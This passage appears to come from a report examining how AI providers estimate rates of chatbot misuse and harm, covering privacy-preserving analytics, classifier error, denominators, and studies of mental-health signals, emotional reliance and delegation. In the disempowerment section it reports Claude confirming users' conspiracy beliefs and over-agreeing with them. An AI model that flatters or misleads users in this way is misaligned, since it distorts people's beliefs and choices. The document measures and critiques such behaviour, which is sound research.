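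*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. The system identifies the attributes needed to answer them, such as topic and type of request, and sorts each conversation under all of them. It then publishes an artificial table with roughly the same patterns as the real one. Analysts can query this table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

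On questions about WildChat, a model using SHIP's table answered 53% to 63% correctly, compared with 6% to 7% using Urania's output. SHIP, unlike Urania, was designed for this kind of test. SHIP scored highest at the strictest privacy setting, which suggests that the scores vary by several points for reasons unrelated to privacy.

Chen and colleagues ask a model to suggest rare categories that the noisy counts may have missed. "Requests for malware" can then appear in the table even if few people made any. Its count still contains noise, so a small number would be weak evidence that anyone had made such a request.

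SHIP also had trouble with conversations that moved through several topics. Its table showed too many short topic sequences and missed the longer ones, because each long sequence was rare even if its topics were common. A system with this weakness could miss an attacker who moves from ordinary chemistry questions to dangerous ones over a long conversation.

### Use on real conversations

Google has applied Urania to real Gemini conversations. In a June 2026 talk at a USENIX privacy conference, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, Pravilov (2026) promised to cover the operational challenges of using Urania in practice. Tucker-Ray and colleagues' study of image-making followed in November. It covered a random sample from 90 days in early 2026, so it was a one-off study rather than continuous monitoring.

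The total ε was at most 0.04 and δ was zero, a far stricter guarantee than in the 2025 experiments. Even so, the study reported about 800 clusters. Random sampling may explain part of this, because an outsider can't know whether a given conversation was included. If each conversation has a chance *q* of selection, the guarantee for all the conversations becomes:

ε for all conversations = ln(1 + *q* × (e^ε − 1))

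If a company samples one conversation in 40, an ε of 1 within the sample becomes about 0.04 overall. But the sample would also contain only one in 40 of the conversations in any misuse campaign.

The study's privacy guarantee applies to single conversations. Someone who had 100 conversations about images in those 90 days would have a total ε of up to 4, which is still useful but much weaker than the guarantee for one conversation. The researchers also removed clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

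Nobody could read the conversations to check the labels, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as showing general directions rather than precise amounts. That imprecision is reasonable in a study of logos and birthday cards, but it is a serious weakness in evidence about harm, where a regulator would want to know how many flagged conversations were actually harmful.

Urania limits what the published results reveal, but the provider still holds the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that also keeps the provider from reading the data. Each user's device encrypts what it uploads. A key service releases the decryption key only to approved programs running in secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that the operator can't inspect. Inside that hardware, a small model sorts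 the text into categories, and only totals with noise added are released.

Outsiders can check which programs have permission to process the data, because Google publishes the code and records each version in a public log. The key service also tracks how often the system has used each upload, so Google can't quietly exceed the privacy budget.

Google uses the system in production, and the published example sorts transcripts from its Recorder app by topic. The system would protect chatbot users' privacy less if the provider also kept an ordinary copy of each conversation. The guarantee covers one upload, so a person who sends several has weaker protection. Cheu and colleagues also warn that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to process it.

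## How labels become rates, and how large the errors are

A published rate can be far from the true rate even when the provider adds no noise for privacy. To say that 0.1% of conversations show some behaviour, a provider has a model label every conversation in a sample, counts the positive labels and divides by the size of the sample. The result depends on how the provider words the question it asks the model, how often the model answers wrongly, how large the sample is, and what the provider divides by.

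Anthropic found in its pilot with outside researchers that mistakes in the labels are also hard to notice, because nobody can read the conversations to check.

### Questions that create problems

In August 2026, Anthropic published guidance it had written for the pilot's researchers on how to interpret clusters. One of its main warnings is about facets that force Claude to make a judgement about every conversation. In an invented example, the facet is the user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a sedentary hobby.

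Questions about harm can go wrong in the same way. If a provider uses a facet to ask for a critique of a conversation in which Claude behaved well, Claude will find something to criticise and state it plainly. Suppose the provider asks "What was the worst mistake in this conversation?" and only 2% of conversations contain a real one. The other 98% will still go into clusters of mistakes, and a label like "gave incomplete advice" could look very common.

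Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such facets. It recommends adding an answer option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering them.

Those changes help, but cluster names can still overstate harm. Clio prompts the model to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and to describe harmful topics specifically. This suits a team looking for misuse, which would rather check harmless clusters than miss a harmful one. When asked about harms, Claude also tends to name a problem even if it is minor, and the cluster's name can then make it sound worse. Anthropic's examples include ordinary legal guidance labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer labelled "overconfidence" because Claude didn't hedge it.

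A cluster's name can lead readers to mistake its size for a rate of harm. Suppose 5,000 conversations in a million end up in a cluster called "Gives uncredentialed legal advice", but most are from tenants asking what a clause in their lease means. The 0.5% figure would be roughly right as the share of conversations that involve legal questions, but far too high as the share in which Claude gives improper legal advice.

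Clio's published accuracy figures offer no reassurance here, because they apply only to topics.

### Why cluster sizes make poor counts

A cluster's size can mislead even if its name is accurate. Clusters differ from run to run, so an analyst could repeat the clustering several times to see how much a share changes. However, this would not reveal an error that occurs in every run.

Clustering also undercounts subjects that tend to come up alongside others, because roughly 10% of conversations span several topics but each conversation goes into only one cluster. If a student asks for help with an essay and then mentions wanting to die, the conversation may count only as essay help. A yes-or-no classifier for suicidal thoughts can count that conversation regardless of what else it contains.

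For these reasons, Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence, including that of harms, with fixed-category classifiers instead.

### When most flags are wrong

Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve misuse, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It catches 90 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 1,000.

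Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, or about one in twelve. If the provider published the raw rate, it would report 0.109%, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.01%. The table shows how the same classifier performs on more and less common behaviours.

| True cases in a million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |
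| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

This classifier would be excellent for measuring how many people ask about coding. For rare misuse, it mostly measures its own mistakes.

Trends are unreliable for the same reason. If new safeguards reduced the true cases from 100 to 10, the number of flags would fall only from about 1,090 to 1,009. Two such counts can differ by up to about 90 by chance alone, so the provider might not notice the tenfold drop in true cases.

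Flags could also surge without any increase in misuse. If a popular crime drama led many viewers to ask the model how poisons work, and the classifier's specificity fell to 99.8%, the number of flags would nearly double.

### Correcting the rate

A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. The observed rate combines correct and wrong flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

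Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the observed rate is 0.00109. The top of the fraction is 0.00109 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.00009, and the bottom is 0.899. Dividing gives 0.0001, the correct rate of 100 in a million.

The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so even a small error in the specificity can be larger than that difference. The next table keeps the same 1,090 flags and changes only the specificity that the provider assumes for its classifier.

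| Assumed specificity | Estimated true cases in a million |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 656 |
| 99.92% | 323 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.89% | −11 |

A difference of 0.05 percentage points multiplies the estimate by more than six, and a difference of 0.01 percentage points in the other direction makes it negative, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less. If the provider assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 100 to 113.

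Measuring specificity precisely enough requires a very large number of harmless conversations. If a provider ran the classifier on 10,000 conversations known to be harmless and got ten false flags, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 99.82% to 99.95%. The corrected estimate would then range from zero to more than 650 cases. To estimate the number of cases to within 50, the provider would need about 1.9 million harmless conversations, almost twice as many as it set out to study. These conversations would also have to resemble real traffic, because a classifier that rarely errs on invented chats may err more often on real ones.

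Having people read some of the flagged conversations is usually easier. If reviewers read 300 of the 1,090 and found 25 real cases, the provider could estimate that between about 60 and 130 of all the flags were correct. That range is still wide, but much narrower than zero to 650.

Researchers using Anthropic Insights can't read conversations. An enforcement reviewer could read them, or the provider could run a second classifier on the flagged conversations, though two similar models may make the same mistakes.

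Reading flagged conversations also doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed. In the example, it missed ten among nearly a million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one. Providers may have to estimate sensitivity from invented cases, which might be more obvious than real ones.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose a provider checks a random sample of 250,000 conversations for some behaviour and finds no cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^250,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/250,000, or 0.0012%. A higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

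If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For a sample of 250,000, the limit is 12,000 cases per billion conversations.

Twelve thousand bad recipes would be trivial, but that many serious attempts to make a biological weapon would be alarming. We would therefore learn very little about bioweapons from finding none in the sample.

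The limit also assumes that the provider would recognise every case in its sample. If the classifier catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 24,000. The absence of a cluster is even weaker evidence, because the aggregation threshold can hide many more cases.

A bigger sample lowers the limit. Finding nothing in three million conversations would bring it down to 1,000 in a billion, and at 2024 prices Clio could process that many short conversations for less than $1,500. But a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them, so the provider would have to rule out every flag before it could say that it found nothing.

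### The October 2026 election analysis

The number of cases behind a published rate can be very small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used Anthropic Insights to study how people talked to Claude about politics. It drew on a random sample of 250,000 US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). The last column of the table assumes that each percentage is a share of all 250,000 conversations.

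| What the conversation involved | Published share | Number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The first two shares have little sampling error. The last is imprecise because it rests on a count of five, which could easily have been three or eight in another sample. Its 95% range is roughly two to twelve conversations, or 0.0006% to 0.005%. If Americans had 100 million conversations with Claude that week (an invented figure), that range would mean about 650 to 4,700 requests that broke the rules.

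Anthropic may have found fewer than five requests that broke the rules. EconoTimes reports that the 0.01% for voting recommendations is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If so, the actual count was probably closer to 15 than 25. If the 0.002% is also an upper limit, Anthropic found about one request that broke the rules, or none.

Labelling errors could matter as much as chance. A classifier with a specificity of 99.998%, far better than the one in the earlier example, would wrongly flag five of 250,000 conversations, so all the cases could be mistakes unless someone confirmed them.

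One way to reduce such errors is to look for violations only among the 1,275 conversations about elections. With a specificity of 99.9%, this would produce about one false flag instead of 250. But it would miss misuse that doesn't mention an election, such as a request for 50 invented biographies to use on fake social media accounts.

Rare categories are also easier for outsiders to distort by planting conversations. Anthropic considers this impractical because outsiders wouldn't know the dates or the question in advance, but both are easier to guess before an election. If there were 100 million conversations that week, the sample would include one in 400, so 2,000 planted requests would add about five to the count and double the published rate. The same 2,000 requests would not visibly change the share for politics.

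Even a perfectly accurate count wouldn't show how much election material Claude produced, because it covers requests, including any that Claude refused. A sample of US conversations might also miss a foreign campaign aimed at American voters.

### Choosing what to divide by

The five conversations make up 0.002% of the whole sample, so election misuse is a small share of Claude's use. They make up 0.4% of the conversations about elections, meaning one in 255 of those breaks the rules.

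The choice of denominator matters more as usage changes. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. If one in 255 of these conversations had broken the rules at both times, violations would have risen to 0.02% of all conversations, even though election users behaved no worse. Anthropic says misuse remained rare.

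The US election figures for 2024 and 2026 are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at under 0.5% of overall use that year, and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Those figures covered Claude.ai and API traffic, including requests through other companies' cloud services, while the 2026 figures cover only US conversations on Claude.ai. API traffic includes automated tasks, such as sorting invoices, that rarely involve elections, so counting it lowers the election share. The rise from about 1% to more than 5% therefore doesn't show that interest in asking Claude about elections grew fivefold.

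Harm can also increase while its rate falls. If a provider's traffic grows from one billion conversations a year to three billion while the rate of some harm halves from 0.01% to 0.005%, the number of cases rises from 100,000 to 150,000.

### Messages, conversations and users

The same problem can look rare or common depending on whether its rate is measured per message, per conversation or per user. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 1,000 replies. If a conversation has ten replies and the errors are unrelated, about 1% of conversations contain at least one. A person who has 500 such conversations in a year has a 99% chance of receiving dangerous advice at least once.

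In general, if an event has a chance *p* of happening in each conversation, a user who has *n* conversations will experience it at least once with a probability of:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance per conversation | 50 conversations a year | 500 a year | 2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% |

A provider could truthfully report that something happens in 0.1% of conversations, even if it happens to 39% of people who use the chatbot a little more than once a day.

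The formula assumes that every user faces the same risk in every conversation, which is often wrong. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year and 0.1% of conversations show the behaviour. If no user has more than one such conversation, half of all users are affected, but if the affected users show the behaviour in every conversation, only 0.1% are. Factual errors are likely to be spread across many people, while emotional dependence on a chatbot is probably concentrated among a few. These patterns can't be told apart from the rate per conversation alone, although the few people affected repeatedly may need much more help.

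To measure the rate per user, a provider has to choose a random sample of accounts and check all of their conversations from the period. A random sample of conversations won't work, because if a provider samples 250,000 out of a billion, someone who had 500 conversations will usually not appear at all and will very rarely appear twice.

Following accounts over time creates new privacy risks, because several topics together can identify a person when one topic would not. The privacy case for Anthropic's pilot relied partly on each study having its own random sample and dates. Anthropic says it would reconsider its threat model if it supported research that follows users over time.

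Even a count of accounts can overstate the number of people, because one spammer may open hundreds. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure covers six months and every reason for a ban, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of five conversations about elections. To turn the bans into a rate of misuse per user, a reader would need to know how many were for misuse, how many people were behind them and how many people used Claude in those six months.

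## What studies of whole user bases have reported

Several published studies cover enough conversations to describe a chatbot's users as a whole. Most of the use they report is ordinary, but some of the studies estimate how many people show signs of psychosis, depend on a chatbot emotionally or let it make personal decisions for them. All of the studies rely on labels assigned by a model, and their percentages often have different denominators.

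### What people use ChatGPT for

OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published the broadest of these studies in September 2025. OpenAI says the study covered 1.5 million conversations, while Harvard D3, a research institute at the university, puts the sample at about 1.1 million.

Software removed identifying details, a model labelled the messages, and the researchers saw only the labels. To relate usage to users' jobs and education, they used a data clean room, a closed system that runs approved queries on combined data and releases only totals. According to United Nations University, each total had to cover at least 100 users.

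Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. According to Deming's blog post about the study, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but that is nearly 50 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

The 1.9% figure is based on topic, so it includes helpful conversations as well as harmful ones. It excludes people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The study also leaves out under-18s, so it can't show how much teenagers rely on ChatGPT for emotional support.

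The labels are the least certain part. Deming calls classifying messages "an art rather than a science", because a message rarely reveals its full context. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human judgement on only 149 conversations from WildChat. If 1.9% of those were about relationships, the check would have included about three examples. Three examples are enough to detect a classifier that fails completely, but too few to measure its accuracy on this topic.

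### Signs of mental health crises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment. It also describes how more than 170 clinicians helped improve the model's replies.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
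| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The two suicide figures are based on different definitions, so they don't cover the same group of conversations.

Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied these percentages to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed at the time, which gives about 560,000 people for 0.07% and 1.2 million for 0.15%. The article says that the 560,000 were turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI didn't estimate how many people were seeking such help, and a person with mania might have been asking about a business plan.

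OpenAI warns that its classifiers produce false alarms, but it didn't publish their error rates with the estimates, so readers can't correct for them.

False alarms could inflate the count of users more than the count of messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% is about 1.75 million a week, or roughly three for each of the 560,000 users. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and a quarter of the flags are mistakes, each the only flag for a different person, then nearly 440,000 of the 560,000 users would be counted by mistake.

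A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8% if they were different users every week.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, and it gives no comparable rate for people who don't use chatbots.

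OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced ChatGPT replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. But it did not give a starting rate for real conversations, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 100 bad replies in 1,000 to 35, or from 10 to 3.5. Whether a reply meets the standards is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

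OpenAI expects to change its definitions and methods, and warns that later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones. A lower figure for suicidal planning in future might mean that users are doing better or that OpenAI is counting differently.

### What a randomised trial added

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, studied whether chatbot use changes how people feel. They combined an analysis of over 3 million conversations with a survey and a randomised trial.

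The researchers used 25 classifiers to check the conversations for emotional signs, such as loneliness, dependence or the chatbot calling the user "honey". No person read the text. The system stored only the labels and internal account identifiers, which let the researchers follow the same users for three months.

"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" studied heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, selected by taking the top 1,000 each day. About 6,000 of them used mainly English. Automated classifiers checked their conversations for signs of emotional engagement. Most of these users triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Among the tenth of users who triggered them most often, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

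An average over all users would hide those few people. But Phang and colleagues chose heavy users, so their sample can't show what share of all ChatGPT users such people make up.

Voice conversations also looked riskier than typed ones. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common when people used voice. However, people choose whether to speak or type, and those who want emotional contact may prefer to speak.

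The trial could test this because the researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, rather than letting them choose. They also assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the full results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

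Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that people assigned to use voice showed more emotional signs than those assigned to use text. The large difference in ordinary use therefore probably came mostly from who chose voice. A provider with only the usage records might have blamed the voice feature and restricted it, with little benefit.

The trial also measured things that chat records don't contain, including how much people socialised with family and friends. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. A holiday or change of season could have had the same effects.

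People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the time people spent on it. Those who socialised less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so differences in time account for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

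The comparison between voice and text has problems too. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, from just over four minutes a day for text to just over six for the engaging voice. Adjusting for time can therefore undo some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who spend six minutes a day typing may differ from those who spend six minutes talking. Also, about 60% of the 2,539 people recruited didn't complete the study.

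Participants used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day on average, so few of them could have been like the heavy users in the records. The trial provides good evidence about why voice and text users differ, but it is weak on the people who seem most attached to ChatGPT.

Surveys can also add information that usage records lack. For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic linked survey answers to Claude usage. The people who delegated most fully to Claude expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year, but were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. An analyst who saw only their conversations might have concluded that these workers had the most to fear.

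### Conversations that could weaken a user's judgement

A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with someone too readily. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They measured what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms:

- *Reality distortion*: Claude's replies could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
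- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets Claude make personal decisions, for example by asking what to text a partner and sending the answer unchanged.

The word "potential" is important because a conversation rarely shows what the user later believed or did. For example, a person who asks Claude to write a difficult message might rewrite it completely before sending.

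A small model first filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each form of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, and also rated the user's vulnerability, for example whether they were in a crisis. The table shows some of the results, with approximate numbers calculated from the published rates.

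| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.33% | 5,000 |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

The clusters describe users who ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had supported. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

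Sharma and colleagues think that the last two rates are probably too low, because someone who comes to regret Claude's advice may never return to say so. But false alarms could also make the rates too high. If the classifiers wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as showing distorted beliefs, that would produce about 750 false cases, more than all the cases the study found.

The boundary between "moderate" and "severe" is another weak point. In tests, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a "moderate" rating would count as within one level even if the human chose "severe". The study grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, of which about 6,000 must have been rated moderate. If one in ten of those should have been rated severe, the severe rate would rise by about half.

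Some classifiers flagged behaviour they were not meant to detect. One meant to detect users who treated Claude as their master also flagged conversations in which users demanded that Claude call *them* master.

The differences between topics are more convincing than the exact rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% on healthcare and less than 1% on software. A classifier could mislabel many conversations and still correctly show that relationship advice carries more of this risk than debugging.

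The researchers checked whether the problem was growing by analysing more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than unrated ones. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and rose sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

The new models may have contributed, but the study can't show that they did. The rise took place over several months, during which the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about mistakes, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

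Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. The same was true when their beliefs seemed to have become distorted, though not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This is a problem for companies that train models on user ratings, because people may rate a reply highly even when it misleads them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented prompts. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The prompts were designed to provoke such replies, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations.

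### How the 2026 pilot worked

Anthropic's own researchers decided what *Who's in Charge?* would measure. In the 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions. Anthropic selected these groups from teams it already knew that had expertise it lacked.

The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group proposed a study and wrote its facets, with technical help from Anthropic's staff. After the trial run on WildChat and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers at its own expense. Its staff checked every cluster before handing over the results. The researchers then had about 60 days to analyse them and send Anthropic a first write-up.

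Under the agreements, according to Anthropic's appendix, the company could review the work only for:

- users' privacy
- information that could help people break its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

Anthropic could not block a finding for being embarrassing. It asked for some corrections to the write-ups, and says these concerned the description of the method.

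These terms protect the researchers' conclusions better than they protect the data. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say over what to share, and nobody outside the company can check what it withheld. The team explained each change to the researchers and later published the data it had given them, so others can at least check their conclusions against it.

| Group | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
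|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These figures cover only clusters from open-ended questions. Oxford's also exclude the badly worded facet that Anthropic withheld completely.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group's paper, says that Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies from the Stanford data, whereas Anthropic says it withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. The results still include a cluster of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals, which suggests that Anthropic did not remove all the misuse. Under either account, the data would be a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is.

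The trial run on WildChat couldn't reveal every badly worded question, because WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic does. A hypothetical question about the user's mood might work well on requests for short stories but give wrong answers on long programming sessions, where Claude might take every pasted error message as a sign of frustration.

Anthropic says its own staff avoid badly worded questions by revising them over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this with real Claude data, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. That made their studies more vulnerable to bad wording than Anthropic's own.

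### What the outside researchers found

Stanford's best-known finding, as Anthropic summarises it, is that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

Shao and colleagues put 56% of tasks in their top two categories, "consequential" and "high-stakes", after excluding the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes. The two categories make up about 37% of all conversations.

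The share of consequential tasks is still large, but the definition is broad enough to include a carefully worded email to a client or a guide for new employees. High-stakes tasks, such as regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability, made up about 8% of all conversations. They were most common in legal and financial guidance, at about 24%.

People seemed to take more care with high-stakes tasks. Conversations about these tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. Users took Claude's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes tasks.

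The 13% may be the most important figure for judging risk. It means that in about 1% of all conversations, or roughly 2,500 in the sample, someone appeared to use Claude's work on a high-stakes task as it stood. Some of these people may have checked or edited the work elsewhere, and the data don't show how often it was wrong.

On high-stakes tasks, users were also less likely to adapt Claude's output (52%, compared with 60% on consequential tasks) and more likely to ask for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken on the tasks where it matters most. But a person who asks Claude to explain a contract clause may be checking more carefully than someone who rewrites a paragraph.

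Some kind of friction, such as a misunderstanding or an unclear request, occurred in 49.7% of conversations. Claude's false statements caused it in 8.3% of these, or about 4% of all conversations. That figure covers only false statements that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure Claude's overall error rate, and the most dangerous errors may be among those nobody noticed.

The labels behind all these figures had little testing. For each facet, the Stanford group compared Claude's labels with its own on ten WildChat conversations. The two sets of labels agreed 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the questions until Claude got all ten right. Ten correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of 74% even on fresh conversations, and these results are weaker evidence because the researchers had used the same conversations to improve the questions.

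The group also checked that the answers were spread across the categories instead of all falling into one. This check can reveal a question that doesn't distinguish between conversations, but random answers would also pass it.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's page on the pilot still listed the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished and gave only early results from each.

The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. The links among states such as enjoyment, absorption and frustration resembled those in a separate study of people browsing the web.

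These results don't show whether Claude affects people's moods or responds to them. A cheerful user may well get a warmer reply. Claude also labelled its own behaviour and the user's feelings, so a friendly tone anywhere in a conversation could have influenced both labels.

METR studied how much time Claude Code saves. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with the time the work took. Early results suggest newer models save significantly more time than older ones. METR plans to use the study to learn how much AI speeds up research, which would matter for safety if AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

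METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with the actual times from an earlier study of developers. This shows that the estimates tend to be higher for longer tasks, but not that they are accurate. If Claude estimated two hours for every one-hour task and four hours for every two-hour task, the correlation would be perfect but the time saved would be greatly overstated. People may also give newer models different kinds of work, which would affect the comparison between models.

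### Which results can be compared

Even figures from the same provider can be hard to compare. For example, three studies of Claude have estimated how much control people keep over the work, but each addressed a different question.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, November 2025 | Conversations in which people worked with Claude instead of handing over the task | 52% |
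| Shao and colleagues, April–May 2026 | Conversations in which the person led and Claude assisted | 72% |
| Anthropic's study of Claude Code | Decisions that people made themselves | About 70% of planning decisions and 20% of decisions about carrying out the work |

The first figure comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The difference between the first two rows could come entirely from their definitions, so it doesn't establish that people took more control over the six months. Anthropic's published results for Claude Code show how much the answer depends on the question. The same programmers appear firmly in charge of deciding what to build but barely involved in deciding how to build it.

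Comparing figures between providers is harder still, because similar numbers can measure different things. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania is the share of users who showed certain symptoms in a given week, whereas the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion is the share of conversations in which Claude might have made someone's beliefs less accurate.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the chatbot explains that this isn't possible. He would probably count towards OpenAI's figure, but the conversation shouldn't count towards Anthropic's figure for reality distortion, because the chatbot corrected him. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman with no symptoms that her colleagues are conspiring against her, the conversation could count towards Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's.

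How rare vulnerability seems also depends partly on which severity cut-off a company uses for the figure it publishes. About 0.33% of Claude conversations involved severely vulnerable users, but 31,222 conversations, or about 2%, involved users who were moderately or severely vulnerable.

Overall rates can also differ because people use the chatbots for different things. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues, while Chatterji and colleagues found that programming was a fairly small part of ChatGPT use. Suppose two chatbots behave identically, with problems in 8% of conversations about relationships and 0.5% of all others. If relationships make up 2% of conversations on the first and 10% on the second, the second's overall rate will be about twice the first's, at 1.25% compared with 0.65%. Comparing rates for each topic would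 be fairer.

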